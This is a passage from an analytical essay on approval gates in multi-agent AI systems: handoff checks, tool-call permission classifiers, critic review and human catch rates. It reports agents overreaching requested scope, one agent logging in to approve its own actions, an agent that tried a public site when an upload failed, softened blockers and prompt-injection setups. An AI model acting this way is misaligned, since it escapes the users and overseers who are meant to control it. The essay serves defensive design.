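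The authority field needs particular care. Sun and colleagues had five models independently judge 240 handoffs. The majority's verdict on whether a handoff named the right authority matched the automatic checker's in only about 65% of cases, compared with 97.5% for the fallback. A separate field naming the responsible person or team would be more reliable than a program that searches the message for that information.

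As the reviewer, the user who asked for the summary can confirm that the message matches the finding. They can't waive the security review, though their deadline makes waiving it attractive. If the button is labeled only "approve", a user could easily think it covers both. A better label would be "the message matches the finding", with a separate route to the security team for security approval.

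If the message is wrong, the reviewer can correct it more safely by inserting the missing fields than by sending it back with a comment, because the comment would go to the same supervisor that softened the finding, and that supervisor may soften the finding again. With the fields restored, the run should take the fallback route.

### Which handoffs need a person

In Sun and colleagues' controls, blockers that were forwarded directly were never lost. That suggests a simpler remedy than a gate. The policy worker fills in the four fields once, and the surrounding program attaches the record, unchanged, to every later message. The supervisor can add any text around the record but can't edit it, so having a person approve the copying would add nothing.

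But a fixed form helps only if its contents are correct. Wang and colleagues gave agents a typed list of who was allowed to see each private detail. With a correct list, the two main models leaked nothing in 48 cases each. With a deliberately wrong list, leaks rose to 44 of 48, as many as with no limit.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, located the weak step more exactly. In their system, one agent reads the user's request, two workers propose settings, and a fourth agent combines the proposals into a decision. The protection works as follows:

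1. The first agent lists each requirement as an exact quotation from the request, together with a condition that a program can test.
2. A program discards any item whose quotation isn't in the request, then signs the list digitally so that later changes are detectable.
3. After the final agent decides, the program tests the decision against every item.
4. If the decision fails, the agents get one chance to repair it. If it fails again, nothing happens.

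With the small model Qwen3-8B, this method cut unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%. On the same runs, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model doing the same check caught 59.0%. Supplying a perfect list eliminated the remaining unsafe decisions, so those errors came from the first step, where an agent turns prose into fields. That step was also easy to attack. One hostile line added before the signing raised unsafe decisions from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b.

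Stricter checks on the list blocked every attack of that kind, but they also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. With gpt-oss-20b, the signed list lowered the share of tasks completed correctly by 28.7 percentage points compared with ordinary structured handoffs. All the tasks were synthetic and had requirements that a program could test, unlike a requirement such as "the summary shouldn't embarrass the vendor."

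These results suggest that code should carry the record and compare the fields. A person is more useful where an agent first interprets a policy, and where code has blocked something that may be harmless.

Another option is to let the receiving agent read the source directly. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, access to a search tool cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while larger teams and explicit roles did not significantly reduce failures. The executors in Sun and colleagues' study couldn't read the policy, and a real worker agent can't either if the policy is confidential. Where the worker can have access, granting it takes less effort than having a person review the handoff.

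A designer can also test whether a handoff is worth having. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) defines the value of a message as the receiver's accuracy when it sees the message minus its accuracy when the message is hidden. The study measures this both when the receiver has independent evidence and when it doesn't, because a message that helps an uninformed agent may mislead an informed one. If the value is negative on a designer's own tasks, the handoff lowers accuracy, and removing it makes more sense than adding a gate.

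Some working products check handoffs without a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a language-model classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The classifier runs at both ends of a handoff to a sub-agent. When the main agent delegates a task, the classifier can refuse. This check has to happen before the sub-agent starts, because inside the sub-agent the main agent's instruction replaces the user's request, and everything in it looks authorised. When the work comes back, the classifier reviews what the sub-agent did, in case the sub-agent was hijacked by something it read, but can only attach a warning to the results. The system stops and turns to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

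The classifier compares a delegated task with what the user asked for, and in the vendor example the user did ask the system to send the summary. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agents' own prose and tool results so that neither can lead it to a bad decision. The policy finding would probably be among the material removed. A classifier like this could stop a supervisor that invented a new task, but it would have little basis for detecting that the supervisor had softened another agent's objection.

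For the vendor system, a reasonable allocation would be:

| Handoff | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor to policy worker | Wrong document or recipient | Code compares the names with the user's request |
| Policy worker to supervisor | Misread policy | Fixed fields with a quotation from the policy; a person if the worker can't fill them in |
| Supervisor to redaction worker | Softened blocker, duty left open, invented permission | A person, if a blocker is open or the message claims a permission without a source |
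| Redaction worker to critic | Wrong version of the draft | Code compares the files |
| Critic to redaction worker | Unclear criticism | None, since another round can fix it |

The handoff from planner to supervisor is omitted because the plan gate covers it. Handoffs proceed without human approval if the fields are complete and the policy check finds nothing outstanding, which helps limit approval fatigue.

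### What reviewing messages cannot fix

Heng states the main objection: "Checking every handoff is not the fix." In one of his experiments, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for its runs, but together they exceeded the limit in all five trials. When they were shown the running total, they still exceeded it in four of five. They stayed within the limit only when the surrounding program counted the runs and refused the twenty-first.

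Inconsistent information can go undetected in a similar way. Heng had agents with different views of the same material merge their terms into one system, and 9 of 40 merges produced a hidden contradiction. A check on each pair of agents never flagged a problem. A check on the whole network removed all nine contradictions but somewhat reduced the quality of the repairs.

In the vendor example, suppose three workers each send the partner a summary of a different contract. Each summary is properly redacted and accurately labeled as redacted in the handoff, but together the three reveal the vendor's prices. Three reviewers, or one reviewer on three separate days, could approve every message without making a mistake. *The Ineliminable Anchor* likewise concludes, from accidents in which every component worked as designed, that checks on the parts can't replace a check on the whole.

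The objection is weaker when the overlaps between agents form a tree, with no loops, because checking pairs is then enough, according to Heng. A single supervisor that holds all the shared information creates such a tree, and the vendor system comes close to this structure. In a swarm, where any agent can pass work to any other, the overlaps don't form a tree. Even with a supervisor, a limit on the whole team needs a program to enforce it.

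An agent may also fail to follow a correct message. Wang and colleagues ran a version with no handoff, in which a single agent saw every limit in its original wording. It still leaked private details more often than an agent that received the typed list of permitted readers. MAST also reports cases of agents acting against their own reasoning. The reviewer at a handoff approves what the redaction worker will read but can't control what it does next.

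How well people would do at such a gate is unknown, because no published trial appears to have placed human reviewers at handoffs and counted what they caught. Sun and colleagues used no human participants, and the figures for restored fields show how models respond to a repaired message, not whether a reviewer would notice that it needed repair. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tests how human participation affects a team of agents, but GPT-4.1 plays the human in its main experiments, and people only checked whether a sample of the scenarios was realistic. A reviewer might not still be comparing messages properly by the fortieth of the day, even though comparing two columns of four fields looks easy.

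Sun and colleagues' own results are the most direct challenge to the case for approving handoffs. They left the same 64 handoffs damaged and changed only what happened when the executor was about to act. A mild instruction to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A strict version of the instruction, a simulated look-up of the permission, and an instruction to request human approval each cut them to zero. If the only concern is preventing the forbidden e-mail, a check at the tool call seems to be enough, regardless of how the message came to be wrong.

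However, 95.3% of the damaged messages still failed to carry the blocker. Any other agent that read one would get the same false account, including an agent that writes the closing report or starts next week's work from the saved notes. The human-approval test also involved no person, and measured only whether the executor requested approval. In a real system, the person would receive a request from an agent that treats the approval as a formality, and the request might well describe it that way. The approval screen therefore has to show the source finding at the tool call as well as at the handoff.

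A handoff gate is hard to justify for the vendor summary if the e-mail already has its own gate and that gate shows the policy finding, because the handoff gate would only prevent a wasted redaction. The case is stronger when the next agent will do days of work based on the message, when several agents will receive it, or when the harm wouldn't come from any one tool call that a designer could have listed in advance.

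## The case for approving individual tool calls

An agent's mistake has little effect outside the system until a tool call carries it out. The planner can write a vague plan, the supervisor can soften a warning and the critic can miss an unredacted price, but the partner receives the summary only if some agent calls a tool that sends it. Stopping that call prevents the harm regardless of what led up to it, as Sun and colleagues showed with a check just before the executor acted.

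The reviewer at this gate also judges a specific action. "Set up billing access" could mean several things in a plan, but a tool call has to name the account and the role. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example from inside the company, in which someone asked for read-only billing access and Claude Code tried to use a role with full administrative control. The request was reasonable, and a written plan would probably have repeated it, so the error first appeared in the arguments of the call, where an automatic checker caught it. The main dispute about this gate is whether a person or an automatic checker should review the calls.

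### How a system chooses which calls to stop

A long run can contain hundreds of tool calls, most of which only read or search. Nobody can review all of them properly, so the designer needs a rule for deciding which ones require approval.

Magentic-UI's rule is called the action guard. The developer gives each type of action one of three labels in advance, and the label decides what happens when an agent proposes that action:

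- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file: the system asks the user.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling a page: the action runs at once.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button: a language model reads the proposed action and decides whether to ask the user.

The middle label is needed because the same type of action can have different consequences. A click, for example, can open a menu or place an order. In the vendor example, looking up the policy is never irreversible and sending the e-mail always is. Saving the draft to a folder falls in between because it depends on who can open the folder. Irreversibility is an incomplete test, though, because the user may not have wanted the agent to read a confidential file, even though reading it changes nothing.

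The twelve people who tried Magentic-UI disagreed about how often it should ask for approval. Six thought that adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval. Four wanted approvals for payments, and one of those four also wanted them for e-mails. Four asked for a third option besides yes and no, which makes sense for an e-mail that is right except for one sentence.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attack scenarios, and none succeeded against the default system. The action guard can't be given sole credit for that result, because the agents also worked in an isolated environment with no saved passwords. When the researchers switched the protections off, they got the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's own web page and approve its own actions, so a gate needs an approval button that the agent can't reach.

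Claude Code sorts calls differently, according to Anthropic's earlier account of its design. It freely runs tools that can't change anything, calls that match the user's own rules, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. In auto mode, all other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission to run any Python program.

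OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user who was approving by hand.

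If Magentic-UI's developer labels e-mails as irreversible, the vendor e-mail would need a check under any of these schemes, but only Magentic-UI would be certain to have a person review it.

### How often people stop a dangerous call

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It published these figures when it announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans would start in auto mode.

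The gap suggests that people read plans but click through prompts without reading them, though neither number measures how often reviewers catch bad actions. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them (98% if two calls in a hundred were bad). People also reject plans because of taste, or because seeing the plan gave them a better idea.

Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to get the work done.

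To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, since only the displayed text had changed. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed.

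| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 143 for the testers alone and 937 for the classifier alone.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

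The testers' 13.6% catch rate may not hold for developers at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and a call can be wrong without looking dangerous.

The experiment didn't report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of the harmful ones. In an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

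Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

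Users chose whether to use auto mode, and those who did may have been more experienced or doing safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag in each mode. Many people in manual mode had rules that let commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in that mode may have involved no human decision at the time.

Anthropic sells the product, and an agent that stops less often is more attractive to buyers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that auto mode still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. His position seems about right. The 75-point gap between the testers and the classifier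 is too large for the study's flaws to explain easily, but it applies to obviously dangerous commands.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But reviewers in its own experiment missed six out of seven dangerous commands, and review that unreliable wouldn't make anything much safer. The advice makes sense if people do better when they set out to examine one important change than when they are clearing their fiftieth prompt of the day. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

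Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar practice by an engineer at Nuro, one of the company's customers. He uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and checks each review before it goes out. The vendor e-mail also goes to other people, and the user sends few such e-mails.

People can do better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software jobs supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve or reject each action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

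The prompts may explain part of the difference. Yan described each action in everyday words and named the amount, data or recipient, while a coding agent often shows a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run.

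The two catch rates still aren't comparable. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and the session had only 18 prompts. Some of the overreach was mild. Of the participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.

### What the "send" request reveals

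In the vendor example, the redaction worker calls the e-mail tool and the system shows the request to the user. Suppose the user isn't tired and reads the whole request.

| Part of the request | What the user can catch | What the user can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A mistyped or unfamiliar address | Whether company policy lets this partner have the summary |
| Message | A wrong name or a careless promise | Whether "cleared for sharing" is true |
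| Attachment | A price that is still readable | Whether the security team has reviewed it |

The user approves because the address is correct, the redaction is clean and they did ask the system to send the summary. But the supervisor passed on the mistaken premise that the approval is a formality, and nothing in the request shows that premise.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how automatic checkers handle calls like this. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, in requests that left limits unstated. One request asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that it could delete only the user's own. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope calls in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

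Of the 143 out-of-scope calls, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The researchers then added a sentence stating the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same calls. The miss rate, which varied by product, fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate calls.

In another test, nine models judged the calls under a common procedure, with different amounts of information. The table shows the share of out-of-scope calls they approved.

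| Information given to the checker | Scope not stated | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus what the tools returned | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current facts about the target | 59% | 1% |

Giving the checker more facts made no difference until it also had the rule, at which point the facts removed most of the remaining errors. For example, a call to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker given the rule "only Alex's jobs" still has to find out whose job it is.

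These were models, but a person at the gate lacks the same information. "Security approval: none" means little to a user who doesn't know that external sharing needs one. A user who sees only the rule can't tell whether someone has already obtained the approval. The screen should show both that policy requires a security review before external sharing and that the policy worker found none on record.

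That information shouldn't come from the agent that wants to send the e-mail. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse when it could read the agent's prose and the tool results, but Yang and colleagues found that tool results helped once the scope was explicit. The surrounding program can account for both findings by copying the policy worker's recorded finding onto the screen and leaving out the redaction worker's explanation of why the e-mail is fine.

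A checker may approve a call even when it detects that permission is missing. Codex's checker rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope calls low on authorisation and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because it assessed the possible damage as small or reversible. A user could reason the same way about a redacted summary. If company policy makes the security review mandatory, the program should refuse to send the e-mail until the review's approval exists, whatever the user clicks.

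Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, which a real company's may not be. Another of their results supports catching the problem earlier. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope calls in 384 runs. Telling the agents the rule in advance worked better than any checker that came afterwards. In a multi-agent system, however, the rule also has to reach the agent that acts, and it can get lost in a handoff.

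### Harm spread over several calls

As with handoffs, a reviewer who approves calls one at a time can miss harm that arises only from several calls together. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) uses the term "cross-tool attack chaining" for the deliberate version, in which one call reads sensitive information, another forwards it, and a third erases the traces, though each may look ordinary by itself.

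The vendor system could do something similar without an attacker. One worker saves the unredacted contract to a project folder so that the critic can compare it with the summary. Later, another worker shares the folder with the partner so that the partner can collect the redacted version. A careful user could approve all three calls, because the first only moves a file within the company, the second shares a folder the user believes is safe, and the third sends the partner an e-mail with a link and no confidential text.

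A fuller prompt for the folder call could prevent this by listing what the partner would be able to open, but only if the designer realised that sharing a folder also shares whatever is added to it later. Claude Code's automatic classifier receives the earlier calls along with the new one, so it has at least some of the information needed to detect a pattern, while a person who sees one prompt at a time would have to remember the earlier ones.

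Sometimes the harm is hidden in the program that a call runs. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. The agent has followed ordinary setup instructions, and neither a person nor a classifier could tell from the command what the program will do. He prefers to run agents without access to anything they could do harm with if someone misled them.

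Refusing a call may not prevent the action either, because agents are designed to look for another way, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, until auto mode stopped it. If the user rejects the vendor e-mail without giving a reason, the redaction worker may treat the refusal as a technical obstacle and upload the summary to the partner's website. The rejection should therefore state that the summary must not be shared by any means, and send the run to the fallback.

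### Letting a classifier screen the calls

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a model should check the calls and leave only a few to a person. In OpenAI's illustration, a reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 actions that would have left the sandbox and denied the other seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Without the reviewing agent, the user would have had to answer 720 questions.

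On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's intent. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections of three kinds, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, in a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even without auto mode, so that result reflects the models much more than the gate.

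The evidence against relying on a classifier comes from tests with ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested Claude Code's auto mode in April, using a benchmark that Yang and colleagues later used. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing in which auto mode let through up to 81% of the actions it should have blocked, and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

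Stronger models haven't solved this. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's checker a stronger model, it missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope calls, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model refused to answer the second-stage requests and the product treats a refusal as a block. False blocks of legitimate calls also rose, on one set from 23 to 134 of 224.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%. A classifier is good at recognising a command that would wipe a disk, but poor at spotting a normal command, such as the vendor e-mail, that breaks a rule it hasn't been given. The user also explicitly asked for the e-mail, and OpenAI's reviewer approves some risky-looking actions because the user requested them.

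People do not necessarily decide well when they get few prompts, either. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the 18 actions first. It let 8 run and passed 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the request. Participants in this group stopped 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for people who had to approve everything. Fewer prompts saved some effort but did not make participants noticeably stricter. Refusing every action the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three actions that the user needed.

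Anthropic's table shows the same problem. Of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, testers had approved 800. If the classifier had instead passed those commands to the testers as ordinary prompts, and they had answered the same way, most would have run. A prompt that explained why the classifier flagged the command might change people's answers, but neither study tested one.

A classifier should therefore be able to refuse a call, not just forward it to the user. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer route, and the user hears about it only if the agent asks or refusals accumulate. Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more deliberate effort than clicking a button.

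Users are not the best people to write the rules for which calls need human approval. In Yan's third group, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, the group stopped only about 40% of overreach. Yan added some of these participants later without random assignment, so this comparison is weaker than the others, but postponing the decision clearly didn't make participants stricter.

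For the vendor system, the designer could keep the action guard's three labels and change what happens under two of them. Policy look-ups would run without review. Uncertain calls, such as saving files or changing a folder's permissions, would go to a classifier that has the policy finding and can block them. Anything that leaves the company would go to a person even if the classifier flags no problem, and the screen would show the rule and the finding beside the e-mail. The program would still block the e-mail while the security approval is missing.

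That is reasonable for a user who sends two or three such e-mails a week. If the system sends a hundred a day, the person approving them will be in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, and most of the protection will have to come from the classifier and the fixed rule.

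## The case for approving the critic's verdict

At a tool-call gate, the reviewer has to work out alone whether an action is right. At a verification gate, the critic has already read the draft, run whatever tests it could and given reasons for its conclusion. If it reports that a price is still readable on page two of the vendor summary, the reviewer only has to open page two. Confirming a specific objection takes less time and expertise than searching a whole document for faults. The reviewer can also still send the draft back, because nothing has left the company.

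A separate critic can also find faults that the worker's own checks miss. In one run described in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), the critic tried a case that a coding agent had overlooked and returned a test that failed. The agent corrected its code and completed the task. Without the critic, the agent ran its own tests and still got the task wrong. Adding a critic raised the total cost by 25% at most.

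A rejection is more useful to a coding agent when it names the failing tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents sequences of 20 requests and ran hidden tests after each one. When two of the models were told only that verification had failed, they repaired about 30% of their mistakes in the first round and 54% to 59% after eight rounds. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three bare rejections. A person who sends work back should therefore include the critic's evidence.

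The same experiment shows why it helps to check work before other agents use it. A request that built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one that built on clean code. Once the agent had repaired the mistake, later requests failed no more often than if the mistake had never happened.

### Which verdicts a person should read

A designer could have a person review every verdict, only the rejections and disagreements, or those plus a random sample of passes. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the workers produce 1,000 outputs, 20% of them bad, and the critic passes 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones.

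| | Critic passes | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Bad outputs | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The critic rejects 16% of the outputs, and three quarters of those are bad. About 9.5% of the outputs it passes are also bad, and a person who reviews only the rejections never sees them.

The next table assumes a perfect reviewer. For disagreements, it also assumes a second critic that is as accurate as the first and errs independently.

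| What the person reads | Verdicts read | Bad outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Every verdict | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rejections only | 160 | 80 |
| Rejections, and passes that the second critic rejects | 246 | 32 |
| Rejections, and a random tenth of the passes | 244 | 72 |

Reviewing only rejections puts the person where a mistake does the least harm, even though a rejection looks like a problem that needs a decision. If the critic wrongly rejects a good draft, the result is usually another round of work. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that correct work had failed, about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the work correct.

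Wrong criticism does more harm if the critic can rewrite the work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex reviewed and revised programs that Claude had written, fixing 3 that didn't work and breaking 13 that did. With the roles reversed, Claude fixed 26 of Codex's failing programs and broke 5 working ones. A sensible rule is to return rejected work to the worker automatically the first time, without letting the critic edit it, and to involve a person if the critic rejects it again or the worker disputes the objection.

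The random sample stops few bad outputs, but it lets the designer estimate how many there are. If a person finds 8 bad outputs among 84 sampled passes, the estimated error rate is 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%. Without the sample, the system would record all 840 passes as successes, and nobody would know that the critic was missing two in five bad outputs.

Reading the cases where two critics disagree looks much better than reading a sample of verdicts, for almost the same workload. That advantage depends on the second critic making different mistakes from the first.

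### Why critics miss what workers miss

A worker and a critic that use the same model have the same training data. If the worker misunderstands a requirement, the critic may misunderstand it the same way and write a test that confirms the mistake. Both can also be misled by the same outside source, such as a message claiming that the security approval is a formality.

Cuadron and Gupta measured the first problem by having ten models review code written by all ten, with nothing to identify the author. The reviewers could run the code and write tests. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten showed no clear difference.

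The GPT models were also about 30 percentage points less likely to reject their own code when it was correct. They seem to have applied a lower standard to code like their own, which isn't quite the same as failing to notice a particular bug. Either way, more bad work passes when one of these models checks its own work.

A critic that uses another model can still be poor. Seven of the ten reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct code from wrong, accepting 77% of the wrong code and rejecting 8% of the correct code. If the critic in the worked example had those rates, about 17% of the outputs it passed would be bad, compared with 20% without a critic.

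*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found somewhat better critics. Three Claude models reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework, all of which had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. The models accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and how much effort it used. Some of those acceptances may have been fair, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

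Both studies used wrong code that had already got past the worker or its tests. A critic in a working system also sees obvious failures, which are easier to reject, so the assumed 40% is possible. But it is a poor estimate for the subtle faults a person would most want help with.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It applies equally to two critics that pass the same bad output. If the critics pass bad outputs at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

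P(both pass) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each critic passes a bad output with probability 0.4, the probability that both pass it is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent critics, 32 of the 200 bad outputs would get past both, as in the table. That number would rise to 80 if their errors always coincided, because the second critic would catch nothing the first missed.

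Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer, so the figures are only a rough guide to critics. In the worked example, 49 bad outputs would get through at a correlation of 0.36 and 44 at 0.26, so changing to another family would stop five more. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second critic that passes only 20% of bad outputs would stop about 19 more. A second critic's accuracy therefore matters more than its family, although a designer who can get a different family at the same accuracy should take it.

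*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the choice more directly with 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

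Running the critic on a different model does not protect against a faulty handoff. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs. The system's checking was wrong in 44 of them, a failure that Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy also lists. Six of those 44 began with a corrupted handoff. In such a run, the critic can correctly confirm that the agents solved the problem they were given, even though it differs from the one the user set.

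In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. One critic noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the locations as verified. A person who saw only that verdict would have had no reason to object.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a critic's independence comes from the evidence it receives and the task it is given. The critic should start from the acceptance criteria and the finished work, and try to disprove the worker's claims. In the vendor system, that means giving the critic the user's request and the policy worker's original finding. If it receives only the supervisor's message, it will inherit the supervisor's mistake whatever model it runs on.

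### How people respond to a pass

Designs that have people review work the critic has passed are useful only if people can find the faults in it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks missed in two, and visibly failed the checks in two. The checks acted as a simple critic, and the instructions warned that they covered only basic functions.

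The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks. The table shows how far people got by testing the code for relevant risks.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more defects were fixed by other routes, bringing the total to 28 (39%). In 34 of the 43 failed tasks (79%), people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it, so asking reviewers whether they feel sure would be a poor safeguard. Time was more informative, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it.

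Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified visible failures but give no separate detection or resolution rate for them. Such a rate would be hard to compare anyway, because the failed check came with a comment pointing out the problem, and participants couldn't finish until the checks passed.

People did better with practice, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The defects were small seeded faults in short programs, and the fix rate ranged from 8% to 75% by task, so 39% is not a general catch rate for people at this gate.

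Still, applying it to the worked example shows how an imperfect reviewer would affect each design. A person who read every verdict and caught 39% of the bad passes would let 49 bad outputs through instead of none. In the sample of 84 passes, the same person would find about 3 of the 8 bad ones, so the designer would conclude that fewer than 4% of passes were bad when the true figure was 9.5%. The designer could correct for this by slipping known bad outputs into the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds.

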